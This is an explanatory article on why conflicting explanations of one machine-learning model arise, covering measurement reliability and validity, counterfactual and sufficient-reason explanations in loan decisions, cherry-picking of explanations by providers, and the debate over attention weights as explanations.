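# When conflicting explanations of one AI model show an invalid method, and when they show several valid answers

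## What it means for two explanations of one model to disagree

Interpretability research tries to work out why a trained machine-learning model produces its outputs. Large models contain millions or billions of numerical parameters, and nobody can read a reason directly from them. Researchers therefore build explanations, which are simplified accounts of the model. An explanation might list the inputs that most affected a decision or identify a small part of the network that appears to produce it. Developers use explanations to look for errors, and people affected by a decision may ask for one as a justification.

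The same method can give different explanations of the same prediction when it is run twice. Suppose a hospital's model predicts that a patient has a high risk of returning within a month. An analyst uses a method that lists the three most important inputs in order, and gets age, number of earlier admissions and blood pressure. She runs it again with the same settings on the same model and patient. The prediction is unchanged, but the list is now blood sodium, number of earlier admissions and age.

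The change may mean very little. *Why do explanations fail?* (Bove, Laugel and colleagues, 2024) points out that many methods treat the model as a black box and generate random artificial data to see how it responds, so two runs can differ even on an identical input. Sampling noise is only one possible cause. The method may not measure importance at all, or the two runs may have addressed slightly different questions. The patient's risk may also be high for several reasons, each sufficient on its own. The analyst needs to know which of these has happened before she acts on either list.

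The same difficulty arises with four kinds of explanation. Importance scores give each input a number for its contribution to an output. A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers hold responsible for a behaviour, usually because the behaviour survives when they ablate the rest (remove it or overwrite its values). A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites the first network's internal activations as sums of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Researchers then try to match those features to concepts. An audit is an investigation, by people or AI agents, that ends in a verdict on a model, for instance that training has left it with a hidden flaw.

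### One fixed model, or several equally accurate ones

Explanations can also differ because they describe different models. Older patients tend to have more earlier admissions, so if the hospital trains its model twice, it may get two equally accurate models, one relying on age and the other on earlier admissions. Statisticians call it the Rashomon effect when many different models have about the same accuracy, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. Explanations of the hospital's two models should differ, and a method that returned the same list for both would hide a real difference.

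When two explanations describe one fixed model, differences between models cannot account for their disagreement. The parameters and the input are identical, so the conflict has to come from the method, from the question, or from the model allowing more than one account. The literature uses the term "Rashomon effect" loosely, and Bove and colleagues apply it to equally good explanations of one model as well as to equally accurate models. The distinction is worth keeping because many equally accurate models show that the training data do not determine which model to use, while many equally good explanations of one model show that the tests do not determine how to describe it.

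If two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on the same model from different random starting points produce conflicting features, the conflict is about one fixed model. This case is easy to misclassify because the SAEs themselves are different networks.

Two explanations must also share an aim before they can disagree. *How can we trust opaque systems?* (Schuster and Boge, 2025) requires this for any test of agreement between methods, and gives the example of SHAP and LIME, two popular tools for scoring inputs. If SHAP summarizes a whole model and LIME explains a single decision, a difference between their results is not a disagreement.

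### Putting a number on agreement

When explanations are sets of items, the usual measure of their overlap is the Jaccard index, which is the size of the intersection divided by the size of the union. The analyst's two lists share age and earlier admissions and contain four different inputs in total, so their index is 2/4 = 0.5. Identical sets score 1, and sets with nothing in common score 0. The index doesn't correct for overlap that would occur by chance, which matters when the sets are large. If two explanations each include 90 of 100 inputs, they must share at least 80, so their index cannot fall below 0.8 even if the inputs are chosen at random.

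Cohen's kappa does allow for chance, and it suits verdicts better than lists. Take an auditing procedure that goes through 100 recorded conversations and marks each as showing a flaw or not. In two runs it marks the same 20 as flawed and the same 60 as clean, and the runs split over the other 20, ten in each direction. Raw agreement is 0.80. Each run marked 30 in 100 as flawed, so two runs marking at random at that rate would agree on "flawed" with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 and on "clean" with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, which makes 0.58 in all. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most there could have been:

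kappa = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52

The correction for chance agreement has the largest effect when one verdict is rare. If two runs each mark ten of 100 conversations as flawed and never mark the same one, they still agree on the other 80, but kappa is −0.11.

For scores, the appropriate measure of agreement is the correlation between the two runs across all the inputs they score. Psychologists have a body of theory on this, because they have long had to deal with tests that give the same person different results on different days.

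### Reliability and the ceiling it sets

The classical model of measurement splits every observed score into two parts:

observed score = true score + error, or X = T + E

Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, use the example of measuring a person's height. The angle of the ruler, the spacing of its marks and careless handling all introduce error, but if the ruler is not biased, the average of many measurements converges on the person's height. Averaging does not remove bias. Jacobs and Wallach cite research on dating websites in which both men and women overstated their height, men more often and by more. The average of many such self-reports would be very stable but too high.

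In classical test theory, the true score (T) is the average that endlessly repeated measurement would give. It therefore includes any constant bias, which is not counted as error (E), so a true score can still be inaccurate.

Reliability is the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from true scores:

reliability = variance of T / variance of X

For importance scores, the variance is taken across the inputs. We can't observe T, but we can estimate the reliability from two runs. If their errors are independent, the runs share only T, and the correlation between them equals the reliability. Two runs that reuse the same random sample also share errors, so their correlation overstates the method's reliability.

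Reliability limits how well the scores can agree with anything else. Let C be some outside criterion, such as the change in predicted risk when the analyst replaces each input by a typical value. Error that is pure noise has no correlation with C, so the covariance of X with C is just the covariance of T with C. Dividing by the standard deviations gives

correlation(X, C) = correlation(T, C) × √reliability

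and since no correlation exceeds 1, the correlation between X and C can never exceed the square root of the reliability. If two runs of the hospital's method correlate at 0.49, a single run cannot correlate with the measured changes in risk at more than 0.7, however sound the method is in principle. Averaging runs raises the ceiling. By the standard formula for pooling k equally good measurements, k × reliability / (1 + (k − 1) × reliability), the mean of four runs has a reliability of about 0.79 and a ceiling of about 0.89.

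A poor result from one run may be only noise, so an analyst should find out how much runs vary before rejecting the method. Reliability sets only an upper limit on how strongly a method's results can correlate with what it is supposed to measure, so even a perfectly reliable method can have a correlation of zero.

### Validity, and why consistent results can lack it

Validity is the degree to which a method measures what people say it measures. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025), which examines the use of language models to grade other models' text, treats random error as a matter of reliability and systematic error as a matter of validity. It also observes that research on these automated graders has mostly examined whether their grades are consistent. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) makes a similar complaint about AI evaluation more widely.

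Importance and "the mechanism behind a behaviour" cannot be measured directly. Psychologists call an attribute of this sort a construct. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, asked how an investigator can defend a claim to measure a construct when no single measure of it is fully adequate. They imagine a test that correlates at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. If the test is used only to predict sweating, the correlation needs no further justification. But if someone claims that the test measures proneness to anxiety, others could argue that it measures something else, such as academic ambition. To support the anxiety interpretation, test scores should correlate with other signs of anxiety, such as ratings of tenseness by people who know the students, and not with signs of ambition, such as career aims.

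Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, gave a procedure for collecting two kinds of evidence about validity. Convergent evidence is agreement between different methods of measuring the same construct. Discriminant evidence is a lack of strong agreement between measures of constructs that are supposed to differ. An investigator measures several traits by several methods and tabulates all the correlations. Reliability and validity then lie on a single scale, where reliability is agreement between two maximally similar methods and validity is agreement between two maximally different ones.

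One of their tables shows how far apart the two can be. In data from 1934, schoolchildren rated their peers on several traits, and a word-association test measured the same traits separately. The ratings of "school drive" had a reliability of 0.89 but a correlation of only 0.16 with the association test for school drive. Noise explains some of this gap, because the association test had a reliability of only 0.36, but even with the noise in both measures, the correlation could have been as high as √(0.89 × 0.36), or about 0.57. Ratings of school drive also correlated at 0.76 with ratings of courtesy and at 0.78 with ratings of honesty, so the children seem to have been consistently recording a general impression of each other.

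A computer can give the same wrong answer every time. Jacobs and Wallach describe a British benefits system that calculated a claimant's monthly income by adding up the wages paid into an account over a month. Someone paid £1,000 on 30 March and again on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month, however many times the calculation was run, and lose benefits as a result.

A procedure that ranked a model's inputs in alphabetical order would agree with itself perfectly, but its rankings would have nothing to do with the model. Changing the model would expose the problem, because the ranking would stay the same. Schuster and Boge's criteria therefore require a method to give similar explanations for similar models or cases, and different explanations where the models or cases differ. As an example of failure, they cite Cynthia Rudin, a critic of after-the-fact explanations, who showed two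 nearly identical heat maps over an image, offered as explanations for two quite different predictions. They don't consider agreement among methods sufficient either, since several methods may agree and all be wrong. They concede that although existing studies show that failing their criteria undermines trust, nobody has yet measured how closely passing them correlates with correct explanations.

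Recent interpretability work assesses whether an explanation is reproducible separately from whether it is valid. A framework in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists stability across random seeds and rephrasings separately from causal validity, which requires the components an explanation names to be necessary, sufficient and specific for the behaviour. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) rates four families of methods for falsifiability, reproducibility and predictability, and finds none that meets all three. Probing, where a researcher trains a small classifier to read some property off a network's activations, passes for reproducibility but gets only a "maybe" on the other two.

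### When the average describes no run

The classical model assumes that repeated measurements scatter around one value. This is reasonable for height, but it can be badly wrong for explanations, because a method may return one of two quite distinct answers.

Suppose that a network has ten components, and that each run of a method gives a score of 1 to one component and 0 to the other nine. Half the runs pick component A and half pick component B. Averaged over many runs, A and B score 0.5 each and the rest score 0. The variance of these averages across the ten components is 0.04 and the variance of the scores in any one run is 0.09, so the reliability, which is their ratio, is about 0.44. Two runs that pick the same component correlate perfectly, and two that pick different ones correlate at −0.11. No two runs agree moderately, so it would be misleading to read the reliability as a sign of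 moderate noise. More runs give a more precise estimate of the average scores, but no single run produces those scores.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper that treats explanations as statistical estimates, gives a simple example of such a network. The input is 0 or 1. Components A and B each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either copy is 1. If either component is ablated to 0, the output still equals the input. "A does it" and "B does it" therefore both fit the network's behaviour perfectly. An analyst who averaged them into "A and B do half each" would wrongly expect removing A to weaken the output.

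An analyst should therefore look at how the runs are distributed before summarising them. Instability is not always a fault. Cronbach and Meehl noted that whether scores should be stable depends on the theory of the construct. A test of passing mood, for example, ought to give different results on different days. Bove and colleagues make a similar point about local explanations, which describe a model's behaviour around a single case. If the model's behaviour changes abruptly from one case to the next, a faithful explanation has to change too.

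Two clusters of answers can come from two mechanisms in the model, or from a method that starts its search at random and gets stuck in one of two bad solutions. Telling these cases apart requires some account of how the method can fail.

### Four ways for an explanation to fail

In a 2009 brain-imaging study, researchers put a dead salmon in a scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain whose activity appeared to track the people's emotions, but the analysis had made many comparisons without correcting for their number. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* presents the study as a warning and sorts the failures of interpretability methods into four kinds.

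Estimation error includes variation between runs due to finite samples, and errors from missing statistical corrections, like the one behind the dead salmon result. *Dead Salmons* also includes variation across hyperparameters, the settings an analyst chooses in advance. This variation should be treated separately, because sampling variation shrinks as samples grow, while two settings can keep giving different answers however large the sample, since they may define different questions.

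Misspecification means that every explanation of the permitted form fits the model poorly, so the error stays high even for the best one anyone can find. For example, if the hospital's model raises the risk only when high age and low sodium occur together, no list that gives each input a separate contribution will describe it well.

An explanatory question is identifiable when exactly one admissible explanation passes its tests, apart from differences that everyone agrees to ignore. When a question is non-identifiable, several incompatible explanations fit equally well. *Dead Salmons* traces non-identifiability to two sources. Underspecification affects methods that predict outputs or labels, because many predictors fit the same data. The remedy is to restrict which explanations are admissible. Overdetermination affects methods that intervene on the network, because networks contain several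 pathways that are each sufficient for the same behaviour. This requires a richer set of interventions.

In the two-component network, an additional intervention can settle the disagreement, but restricting the analyst to the smallest explanation that works cannot. A alone and B alone are equally small, and swapping them leaves the network unchanged, so no rule that treats them alike can choose between them. If the input is set to 0 and A is forced to 1, the network outputs 1, whereas the explanation in which only B matters predicts 0. Forcing B to 1 instead rules out the explanation in which only A matters, which leaves the one that includes both components. The wiring made the right interventions obvious in this case. For large networks, where a backup pathway may operate only in some contexts, *Dead Salmons* treats finding interventions that distinguish between rival explanations as an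 open problem.

The last failure is a mismatch between what researchers measure and what they claim. For example, a researcher trains a probe that recovers a concept from a network's activations, and reports that the network computes with that concept. The probe shows that the information is present, not that the network uses it. Similarly, intervening on a component can have a definite, measurable effect without showing that the mechanism is located there. Researchers can catch many of these errors by using null models, which are comparison systems that lack the mechanism, such as networks with randomised weights.

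Two investigators can also disagree because they use the same word differently. In an example from Cronbach and Meehl, one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" to mean open assault, while another also includes repressed hostility. The same evidence can then convince one that a test measures aggressiveness and convince the other that it does not. The meanings of "important" and "responsible" vary at least as much when people apply these words to parts of a network.

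The classification is useful for diagnosis because each failure responds differently when the analyst collects more data, applies a new kind of test or restates the question. The responses in the table follow from the definitions.

| Failure | More data or larger samples | A new kind of test | A restated question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | Runs converge on one explanation | Adds information, but each test brings its own noise | Leaves the noise as it was |
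| Misspecification | Runs may converge, on an explanation that still fits badly | Confirms the poor fit | Helps if it admits explanations of a richer form |
| Non-identifiability | The rivals remain, and continue to fit equally well | Separates rivals that make different predictions | Helps if a coarser answer will do, such as "either pathway is enough" |
| Mismatch between quantity and claim | Runs agree ever more closely on the wrong quantity | The claim fails a direct test although the original score was high | Cures it, once the claim covers only what the method measured |

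Running fewer tests cannot make a question identifiable. As long as some explanation answers every test correctly, dropping a test never reduces the number of explanations that pass all the remaining ones. An analyst can instead restate the question to ask for a coarser answer, so that explanations that differed over the pathway now count as one.

A single result can suffer from more than one failure. *Dead Salmons* gives the example of a language model with random weights whose activations appear to carry information about the sentiment of film reviews, and attributes this to both estimation error and mismatch. Its central claim is that non-identifiability is the deepest of the four failures, because standard statistics can deal with estimation error and null models with much of the mismatch. This is open to doubt, as some researchers hold that the documented failures belong to particular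 methods and that better methods will remove them. *Dead Salmons* replies that many of the improvements so far, such as limiting the capacity of probes and comparing results with random baselines, are statistical remedies that researchers introduced one case at a time. That describes those fixes fairly, but it does not show how often non-identifiability causes conflicts between explanations. The cause will vary from case to case, and if a method's runs converge as the sample grows, the conflict between them came from noise alone.

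### Compatible, equivalent and incompatible explanations

The two explanations may still differ after we rule out noise and mismatch. How much this matters depends on how they are related.

Compatible explanations can both be true. Schuster and Boge ask why there is a rainbow in the sky. One answer derives it from the laws of optics and the state of the atmosphere. Another traces the path of sunlight into and out of the raindrops. These answers don't contradict each other, and which is more useful depends on who is asking. The hospital's two lists may also be compatible, if age, sodium and blood pressure all raise the patient's risk and each list leaves one out only because it is limited to three inputs.

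Two explanations are equivalent if they make the same claims in different terms, just as the same temperature can be given in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Rotating a set of internal directions in a neural network can often produce another set that carries exactly the same information, so two analysts who name different directions may be describing the same thing.

Incompatible explanations predict different results for at least one test that could be run, so at least one of them is wrong about that result. "Only A matters" and "only B matters" are incompatible in this sense, even though both reproduce the two-component network's ordinary behaviour without error. Bove and colleagues instead call explanations "incompatible" whenever they come from different methods and contradict each other, and "unstable" when they come from the same method and do so. These terms identify the source of a conflict,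 but not whether both explanations could be true.

A measure of overlap cannot show whether two explanations are equivalent, compatible or incompatible. The Jaccard index is 0 for two equivalent sets of rotated directions, for two compatible sufficient causes, and for two incompatible circuits that share no components. How two explanations relate depends on what each one claims about its set, and sometimes on a single word of that claim. "A is enough to produce the output" and "B is enough to produce the output" can both be true of the same network, but "only A is enough" and "only B is enough" cannot. Explanations given as a list or diagram usually leave the reader to guess whether "only" is meant.

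When several explanations pass the stated tests for a stated question because they are compatible or equivalent, all of them are valid answers, and an honest report includes them all. How to treat incompatible explanations that no test has yet separated is disputed. *Dead Salmons* regards explanations as useful models for a purpose, and recommends reporting the whole set that fits rather than an arbitrary one. A realist, who thinks that the network implements one particular algorithm, will take the same set as a sign that the work is unfinished. The small network gives the realist some support, because the false explanation "only A matters" had a perfect score on every test applied before the extra intervention.

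## Loan decisions with several true explanations

Suppose a bank's model approves a loan if the applicant's income is at least 50 or their savings are at least 20, both in thousands of euros. It refuses an applicant with an income of 40 and savings of 10. A tool for explaining decisions runs twice on this refusal. One run reports that an income of 50 would have secured the loan, and the other reports that savings of 20 would have. Both explanations are true, but they have no features (model inputs) in common, so their Jaccard index is 0.

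Each answer is a counterfactual explanation, which describes a change to the inputs that would have altered the decision. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) proposed explaining automated decisions this way. It focuses mainly on the smallest change that would produce the outcome a person wants, but adds that a range of different changes may often be more helpful.

The model does not determine which change is smaller, so any ranking of the two answers depends on how someone chooses to compare them. Each answer changes one feature by 10. Relative to the applicant's current position, the income change is smaller, because income has to rise by a quarter while savings have to double. But someone who can save 1 a month and has no prospect of a pay rise would consider the savings change smaller.

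### Reasons that guarantee a decision

An applicant with an income of 60 and savings of 30 meets both of the bank's conditions, and the model approves the loan. A minimal sufficient reason is a set of the applicant's feature values that guarantees the decision whatever values the other features take, and that has no smaller subset that also guarantees it. The income of 60 is one such reason, because the model would approve the loan even if the applicant had no savings. The savings of 30 are another. Income and savings together also guarantee approval, but they are not a minimal reason, since either is enough alone. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, call a minimal sufficient reason an abductive explanation. In logic it is a prime implicant of the decision.

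A reason can be sufficient for a decision without being necessary for it. The model would still approve this applicant if income alone fell to 40 or savings alone fell to 10, just as the two-component network kept its output when either component was ablated.

To check a counterfactual explanation, an auditor enters the changed values and sees whether the decision changes. A sufficient reason is usually harder to check because it must hold for every possible value of the remaining features. One query is still enough for the bank's rule, because higher savings never count against an applicant. If the model approves an income of 60 with no savings, it approves that income with any savings. But if a model has 20 yes-or-no features and a reason fixes five of them, the rest can be combined in 2^15, or 32,768, ways. Ignatiev and colleagues translate the model into logical formulas and have a solver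 search for a combination that keeps the named values but changes the decision. If the solver proves that none exists, the reason is sufficient. Testing a random sample of combinations could not prove this, although it could find a combination that disproves it.

These checks also catch wrong answers. A single query is enough to disprove the claim that an income of 48 would have secured the loan. One query also disproves the claim that savings of 10 are a sufficient reason for refusal, since the model approves anyone with those savings and an income of 50. The only minimal sufficient reason for the refusal is the applicant's income and savings together. The sentence "we refused you because your savings were too low" is therefore true if it means that higher savings would have changed the decision, but false if it means that low savings guaranteed it.

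Income is also not the only reason for the other applicant's approval, although the income reason passes its test. A tool that returns one reason per run gives no evidence that this reason is the only one. Even if the tool returns the same reason every time, that may be because it always searches in the same order.

### Why there can be so many reasons

Sufficient reasons and counterfactual changes are closely linked. The table lists each minimal change as the set of features that would need new values to reverse the decision, but not the values themselves. A set is minimal if no smaller set within it would be enough.

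| Applicant | Decision | Minimal changes that reverse it | Minimal sufficient reasons for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income 40, savings 10 | Refusal | {income}, {savings} | {income, savings} |
| Income 60, savings 30 | Approval | {income, savings} | {income}, {savings} |

Ignatiev and colleagues prove that each of the last two columns determines the other, building on work from the 1980s about diagnosing faulty systems. A hitting set of a collection of sets contains at least one member of each set. The minimal sufficient reasons for a decision are exactly the minimal hitting sets of its minimal changes, and vice versa.

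Suppose a reason shared no feature with some minimal change. We could then make the change and leave the reason intact. The change would reverse the decision, but the reason would guarantee that it stayed the same, which is a contradiction. Every reason must therefore share a feature with every minimal change. Conversely, if a set of features includes at least one from every minimal change, holding the set fixed blocks every way of reversing the decision, so the set is sufficient.

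Because of this duality, a decision can have many more sufficient reasons than minimal changes. Suppose the bank has k requirements, and an applicant can meet each one in two ways. One requirement might be a high income or high savings, and another a permanent job or a guarantor. If an applicant meets every requirement in both ways, the approval is reversed only when both ways of meeting one requirement fail, so there are k minimal changes with two features each. A sufficient reason has to include one feature from each pair, and there are 2^k ways to choose them. Three requirements give 3 minimal changes and 8 reasons, while twenty give 20 and 1,048,576.

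Two of those million reasons, picked at random, would share about half their features, giving a Jaccard index of about a third, and would almost never be identical. A tool that picked a reason at random would therefore look very unreliable, although the model is simple and every reason is provably correct. Swapping "and" and "or" in the bank's rule instead produces a few reasons and an exponential number of minimal changes.

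Anyone who has all the minimal changes can in principle work out all the reasons. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) notes that finding a smallest hitting set is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast in every case, though modern solvers can do it in practice. For a decision tree with yes-or-no features, *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) shows that the time needed to compute all the minimal changes grows only polynomially with the number of features and the size of the tree, while the time needed to compute all the sufficient reasons can grow faster than that.

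A trained model's decision can also have many sufficient reasons. Ignatiev and colleagues studied ensembles of 50 small decision trees per class and listed every minimal reason and minimal change for each case in six public datasets. On a lending dataset, the average decision had 1.8 reasons and 2.0 minimal changes. On a set of 1,000 German credit cases, it had 59.2 reasons and 66.8 minimal changes, and listing them took about 17 seconds per case. Few applicants would want to read 59 reasons. A useful summary is the list of features that can each reverse the decision on their own, because, by the duality, these are exactly the features that appear in every sufficient reason.

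### Disagreement among counterfactual tools

Most counterfactual tools search for one explanation that scores well on some measure, such as closeness to the original case, rather than listing every explanation. Brughmans, Melis and Martens (2024), in *Disagreement amongst counterfactual explanations*, measured how much the result depends on the tool. They trained a random forest and a neural network on each of 40 public datasets, then generated 192,000 explanations by applying 12 methods to 200 cases per model. Ten of the methods generate counterfactuals, including four variants of the NICE algorithm. The other two were SHAP, from which they took the seven highest-scoring features, and Anchors, which searches for conditions under which a prediction holds.

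Across the ten counterfactual methods, an average of 99.6% of features were missing from at least one explanation of a given case, so someone who wanted to keep a particular feature out of an explanation could nearly always do so by switching methods. The share of features that appeared in at least one explanation, called the feature span, averaged 62.1% for the random forests and 63.3% for the neural networks, and ranged from about 20% to 100% between datasets.

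Short explanations leave out most features anyway, which makes the 99.6% less striking. The NICE variant designed to change few features altered 15.7% of them on average in the random forests, so it alone would score 84.3%. The measure is also calculated for one feature at a time, so it does not show whether a provider could avoid sex, race and marital status all at once.

The feature span has a different weakness, which is that a counterfactual can reverse the decision and still contain changes that did nothing to reverse it. "With an income of 50 and a different postcode, you would have got the loan" is true under the bank's rule, but it wrongly suggests that the postcode matters. One of the ten methods, GeCo, changed about 74% of all features on average. In one example, the model predicted that a person in census data earned less than $50,000 a year. Two NICE variants changed only the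 person's capital gains, to $8,614. GeCo changed marital status, race, age and native country, and moved a statistical weight in the record from 195,693 to 195,695.

In the random forests, the four methods that aim only for small changes had a span of 37.4%, compared with 57.5% for the six that also aim for realistic cases. Unnecessary changes may therefore account for some of the measured disagreement. Brughmans and colleagues stress that disagreement between counterfactuals doesn't make any of them wrong, since each one reverses the decision. But a counterfactual that reverses the decision can still mislead people about which features had to change if it includes unnecessary changes.

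Runs of a single method can differ too. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, tested the random version of a tool called DiCE. The search replaces the value of one randomly chosen feature with a value from another case in the training data, then tries two features, and so on, until a change reverses the decision. Over 500 cases, the average number of changed features varied more when they changed the seed of the search than when they retrained the model with a new seed.

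Such a search, applied to the bank's rule, would sometimes return income and sometimes savings. This variation isn't estimation error, and more runs would only make it more likely that both are found.

### Who chooses the explanation

A refused applicant usually sees only the explanation that the lender selects. In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) warn that explanations which highlight a few features give decision makers unchecked power. These explanations include counterfactuals and the "principal reason" statements that US law has long required.

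*Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, by Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou, describes how a provider could exploit its power to choose an explanation. It could switch methods, adjust a method's settings, or rerun a random method until it got a convenient explanation, which would still be technically correct. The choice may do no harm when a company is debugging its own model, but a bank and a refused applicant have opposing interests. The bank might hide discrimination or steer customers towards whatever earns it the most.

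The lender might also give helpful explanations to the people it wants as customers and discouraging ones to everyone else. Under the rule about income and savings, it could tell each favoured applicant about the easier change and the others about the harder one. Every explanation would pass a check against the model, so an auditor would have to compare groups of applicants to find the pattern.

A lender could give applicants several explanations so that they can pick the one they can act on. Brughmans and colleagues object that a full set may overwhelm people and reveal too much of the model to competitors. Both objections are stronger for a decision with 67 minimal changes than for one with two.

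Another proposal is to combine the explanations. Pirie, in *Towards Ensemble Explanation Strategies and Solving the Disagreement Problem in XAI*, ranks counterfactuals from several tools by their closeness, brevity and agreement with each other. The paper reports better agreement on five health and finance datasets, though the results are preliminary. Any combined explanation needs to be checked against the model. For example, the model still refuses the applicant at an income of 45 and savings of 15, the point halfway between the two counterfactuals. Brughmans and colleagues add that different ways of combining explanations might also disagree with each other. They prefer to have the provider document its choices and submit them to a third party.

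A provider could also fix its rule for selecting explanations in advance. Hinns and colleagues imagine a lender who tells a woman that she would have got the loan if she had earned €10,000 more and worked for two more years. She would also have got it if she had identified as male. The lender claims to prefer explanations with fewer changes, so by that standard he should have given her the second one. Hinns and colleagues call an explanation cherry-picked if, among all the explanations that the provider's models and methods produce, it does not rank first under the provider's real ranking rule.

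The timing matters because a provider who has already seen the candidate explanations can often find a respectable rule that favours the one it wants. In another of their examples, one candidate changes income and gender, while a second makes small changes to income and age and switches a temporary job to a permanent one. A rule that prefers fewer changed features favours the first. A standard distance measure on rescaled features favours the second, which leaves gender out, because its distance is 1.025 compared with 1.044 for the first.

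Auditors would struggle to detect afterwards that a provider had secretly selected which explanations to report. In one test on census data, a provider generated candidate explanations with ten random seeds and avoided any that changed sex, relationship or marital status, while claiming to report the one with the fewest changes. The first ten cases gave no sign of this, but in the first 100, eight of the reported explanations broke the stated rule.

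Quality scores don't help much either. Hinns and colleagues made 100 paired comparisons between a search that could change any feature and one that could not change sensitive ones. The restricted search changed fewer features on average in 25 of them, so hiding the sensitive features sometimes made the explanations look better. An auditor who reproduces a reported explanation also learns nothing about runs the provider left out.

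They recommend that providers disclose their full procedure, that policy set the random seeds beforehand, and that regulators agree on standards for each field. If a model is small enough, an auditor could also list every minimal change exactly, as Ignatiev and colleagues did, and the list would not depend on a seed.

A rule for choosing explanations can hide relevant features even if it is fixed in advance. If a bank announces that its explanations will mention only features that applicants can act on, they will never mention gender, and none of them will count as cherry-picked. Such explanations may help an applicant who wants to know how to get a loan next time, but they won't help one who suspects discrimination and wants to contest the refusal.

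## Importance scores for input features

Readers usually assume that the input with the highest importance score contributed most to the output. In 2019, researchers in language processing published conflicting papers on whether one common kind of score could be interpreted this way. Much of the disagreement was about what to conclude when two very different sets of scores fit the same prediction.

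The importance scores were attention weights. Many language models of the time used a recurrent network, which reads a text word by word and produces a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each word. An attention mechanism, trained along with the rest of the model, gave each hidden state a weight. The weights summed to 1, and the model based its prediction on the weighted average of the hidden states. Researchers often highlighted the most heavily weighted words in a heat map of the text, which made it easy to take those words as the model's reasons.

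### The dispute over attention weights

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested two properties they thought an explanation should have. Attention weights should correlate with other measures of a word's importance, and very different weights should lead to a different prediction. Their models classified texts, answered questions about passages and judged whether one sentence followed from another.

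For the first property, Jain and Wallace compared the weights with gradients and with the change in output after deleting each word. Gradients measure how fast the output changes as the input for a word changes. They used Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones. The average tau between weights and gradients was about 0.44 for film reviews, 0.07 for one class of newsgroup posts and −0.02 for one question-answering task. In a simpler model, whose hidden states each depended on a single word, it was about 0.67 for the film reviews. A recurrent network's hidden states also carry information from the surrounding words, so a weight on the position of "waste" applies to that information as well as to the word itself. Gradients and deletion agreed with each other better than either agreed with attention, though Jain and Wallace did not treat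 either as the ground truth.

To test the second property, they held the hidden states fixed and changed only the weights. They shuffled each text's weights 100 times, and also searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while moving the prediction by no more than 0.01, or 0.05 in question answering. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the replacement weights highlighted "was", but the model's output was 0.01 with either set. Such cases were common. The main exception was a task in which models looked for diabetes in hospital discharge summaries. When a model had found diabetes, changing the weights changed the output, probably because a few words in the summary determined the answer.

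The arithmetic of these models makes replacements easy to find. Let s₁ be the score that the final layer would give to the first hidden state on its own, s₂ the score for the second, and so on. For a yes-or-no prediction, the score for the whole text is

score = α₁s₁ + α₂s₂ + … + αₙsₙ

where the α's are the attention weights. Any weights that give the same average also give the same prediction. A score of −4.6 corresponds to a probability of 0.01, so if "waste" and "was" both score −4.6, all the weight can move from one to the other without any effect. The film reviews averaged 179 words, which leaves 179 weights to adjust and only one number to preserve. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, made this point in their reply, and were not surprised that the search had succeeded.

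Jain and Wallace's argument from the replacements has two premises and a conclusion:

1. If the attention weights explain a prediction, then very different weights would have led to a different prediction.
2. For many predictions, very different weights lead to almost the same prediction.
3. Therefore, the attention weights do not explain those predictions.

The second premise holds, and Wiegreffe and Pinter confirmed a version of it. Whether the first is true depends on what "explain" means. If an explanation must name something whose absence would have changed the prediction, the premise is true and the conclusion follows. But an explanation can also name something that was enough for the prediction, such as the high income of the applicant who met both of the bank's conditions. Jain and Wallace allowed for this by writing that a prediction might have several plausible explanations, in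 which case they wanted the model to highlight them all.

Wiegreffe and Pinter's main reply was that the existence of one explanation does not make it exclusive:

1. Two explanations of the same prediction can both be correct.
2. The replacement weights are at most a second explanation.
3. Therefore, their existence does not show that the original weights fail to explain the prediction.

This argument answers the objection but gives no reason to believe the original heat map. Someone who had picked the highlighted words at random could use the same defence. Wiegreffe and Pinter conceded that the replacements should worry anyone who wants a single faithful account of a prediction. They also found the evidence of weak correlation with other measures convincing.

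They also objected to how Jain and Wallace replaced the weights. A trained attention mechanism computes its weights from the text, but the search chose new weights separately for each text, and the mechanism might never produce them. As a test of whether the output depended on the weights, this is no worse than any other ablation. But the inserted weights are a poor alternative explanation of what the model did, because the model actually put its weight on "waste".

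### Tests with uniform weights, new seeds and retrained models

Wiegreffe and Pinter then looked for positive evidence, using recurrent networks on two-class tasks. They first forced a model to give every hidden state equal weight. On two news datasets, this barely lowered the F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1), which fell from 0.964 to 0.960 on one and from 0.942 to 0.934 on the other. They concluded that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it" and dropped both datasets, since a model that doesn't depend on its attention weights will perform about as well with different ones.

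They also retrained the model from eight random seeds to see how much attention weights vary between training runs. The weights were fairly stable for single sentences from film reviews but differed a good deal for discharge summaries of patients without diabetes. This made the large differences that Jain and Wallace had found for those summaries less remarkable.

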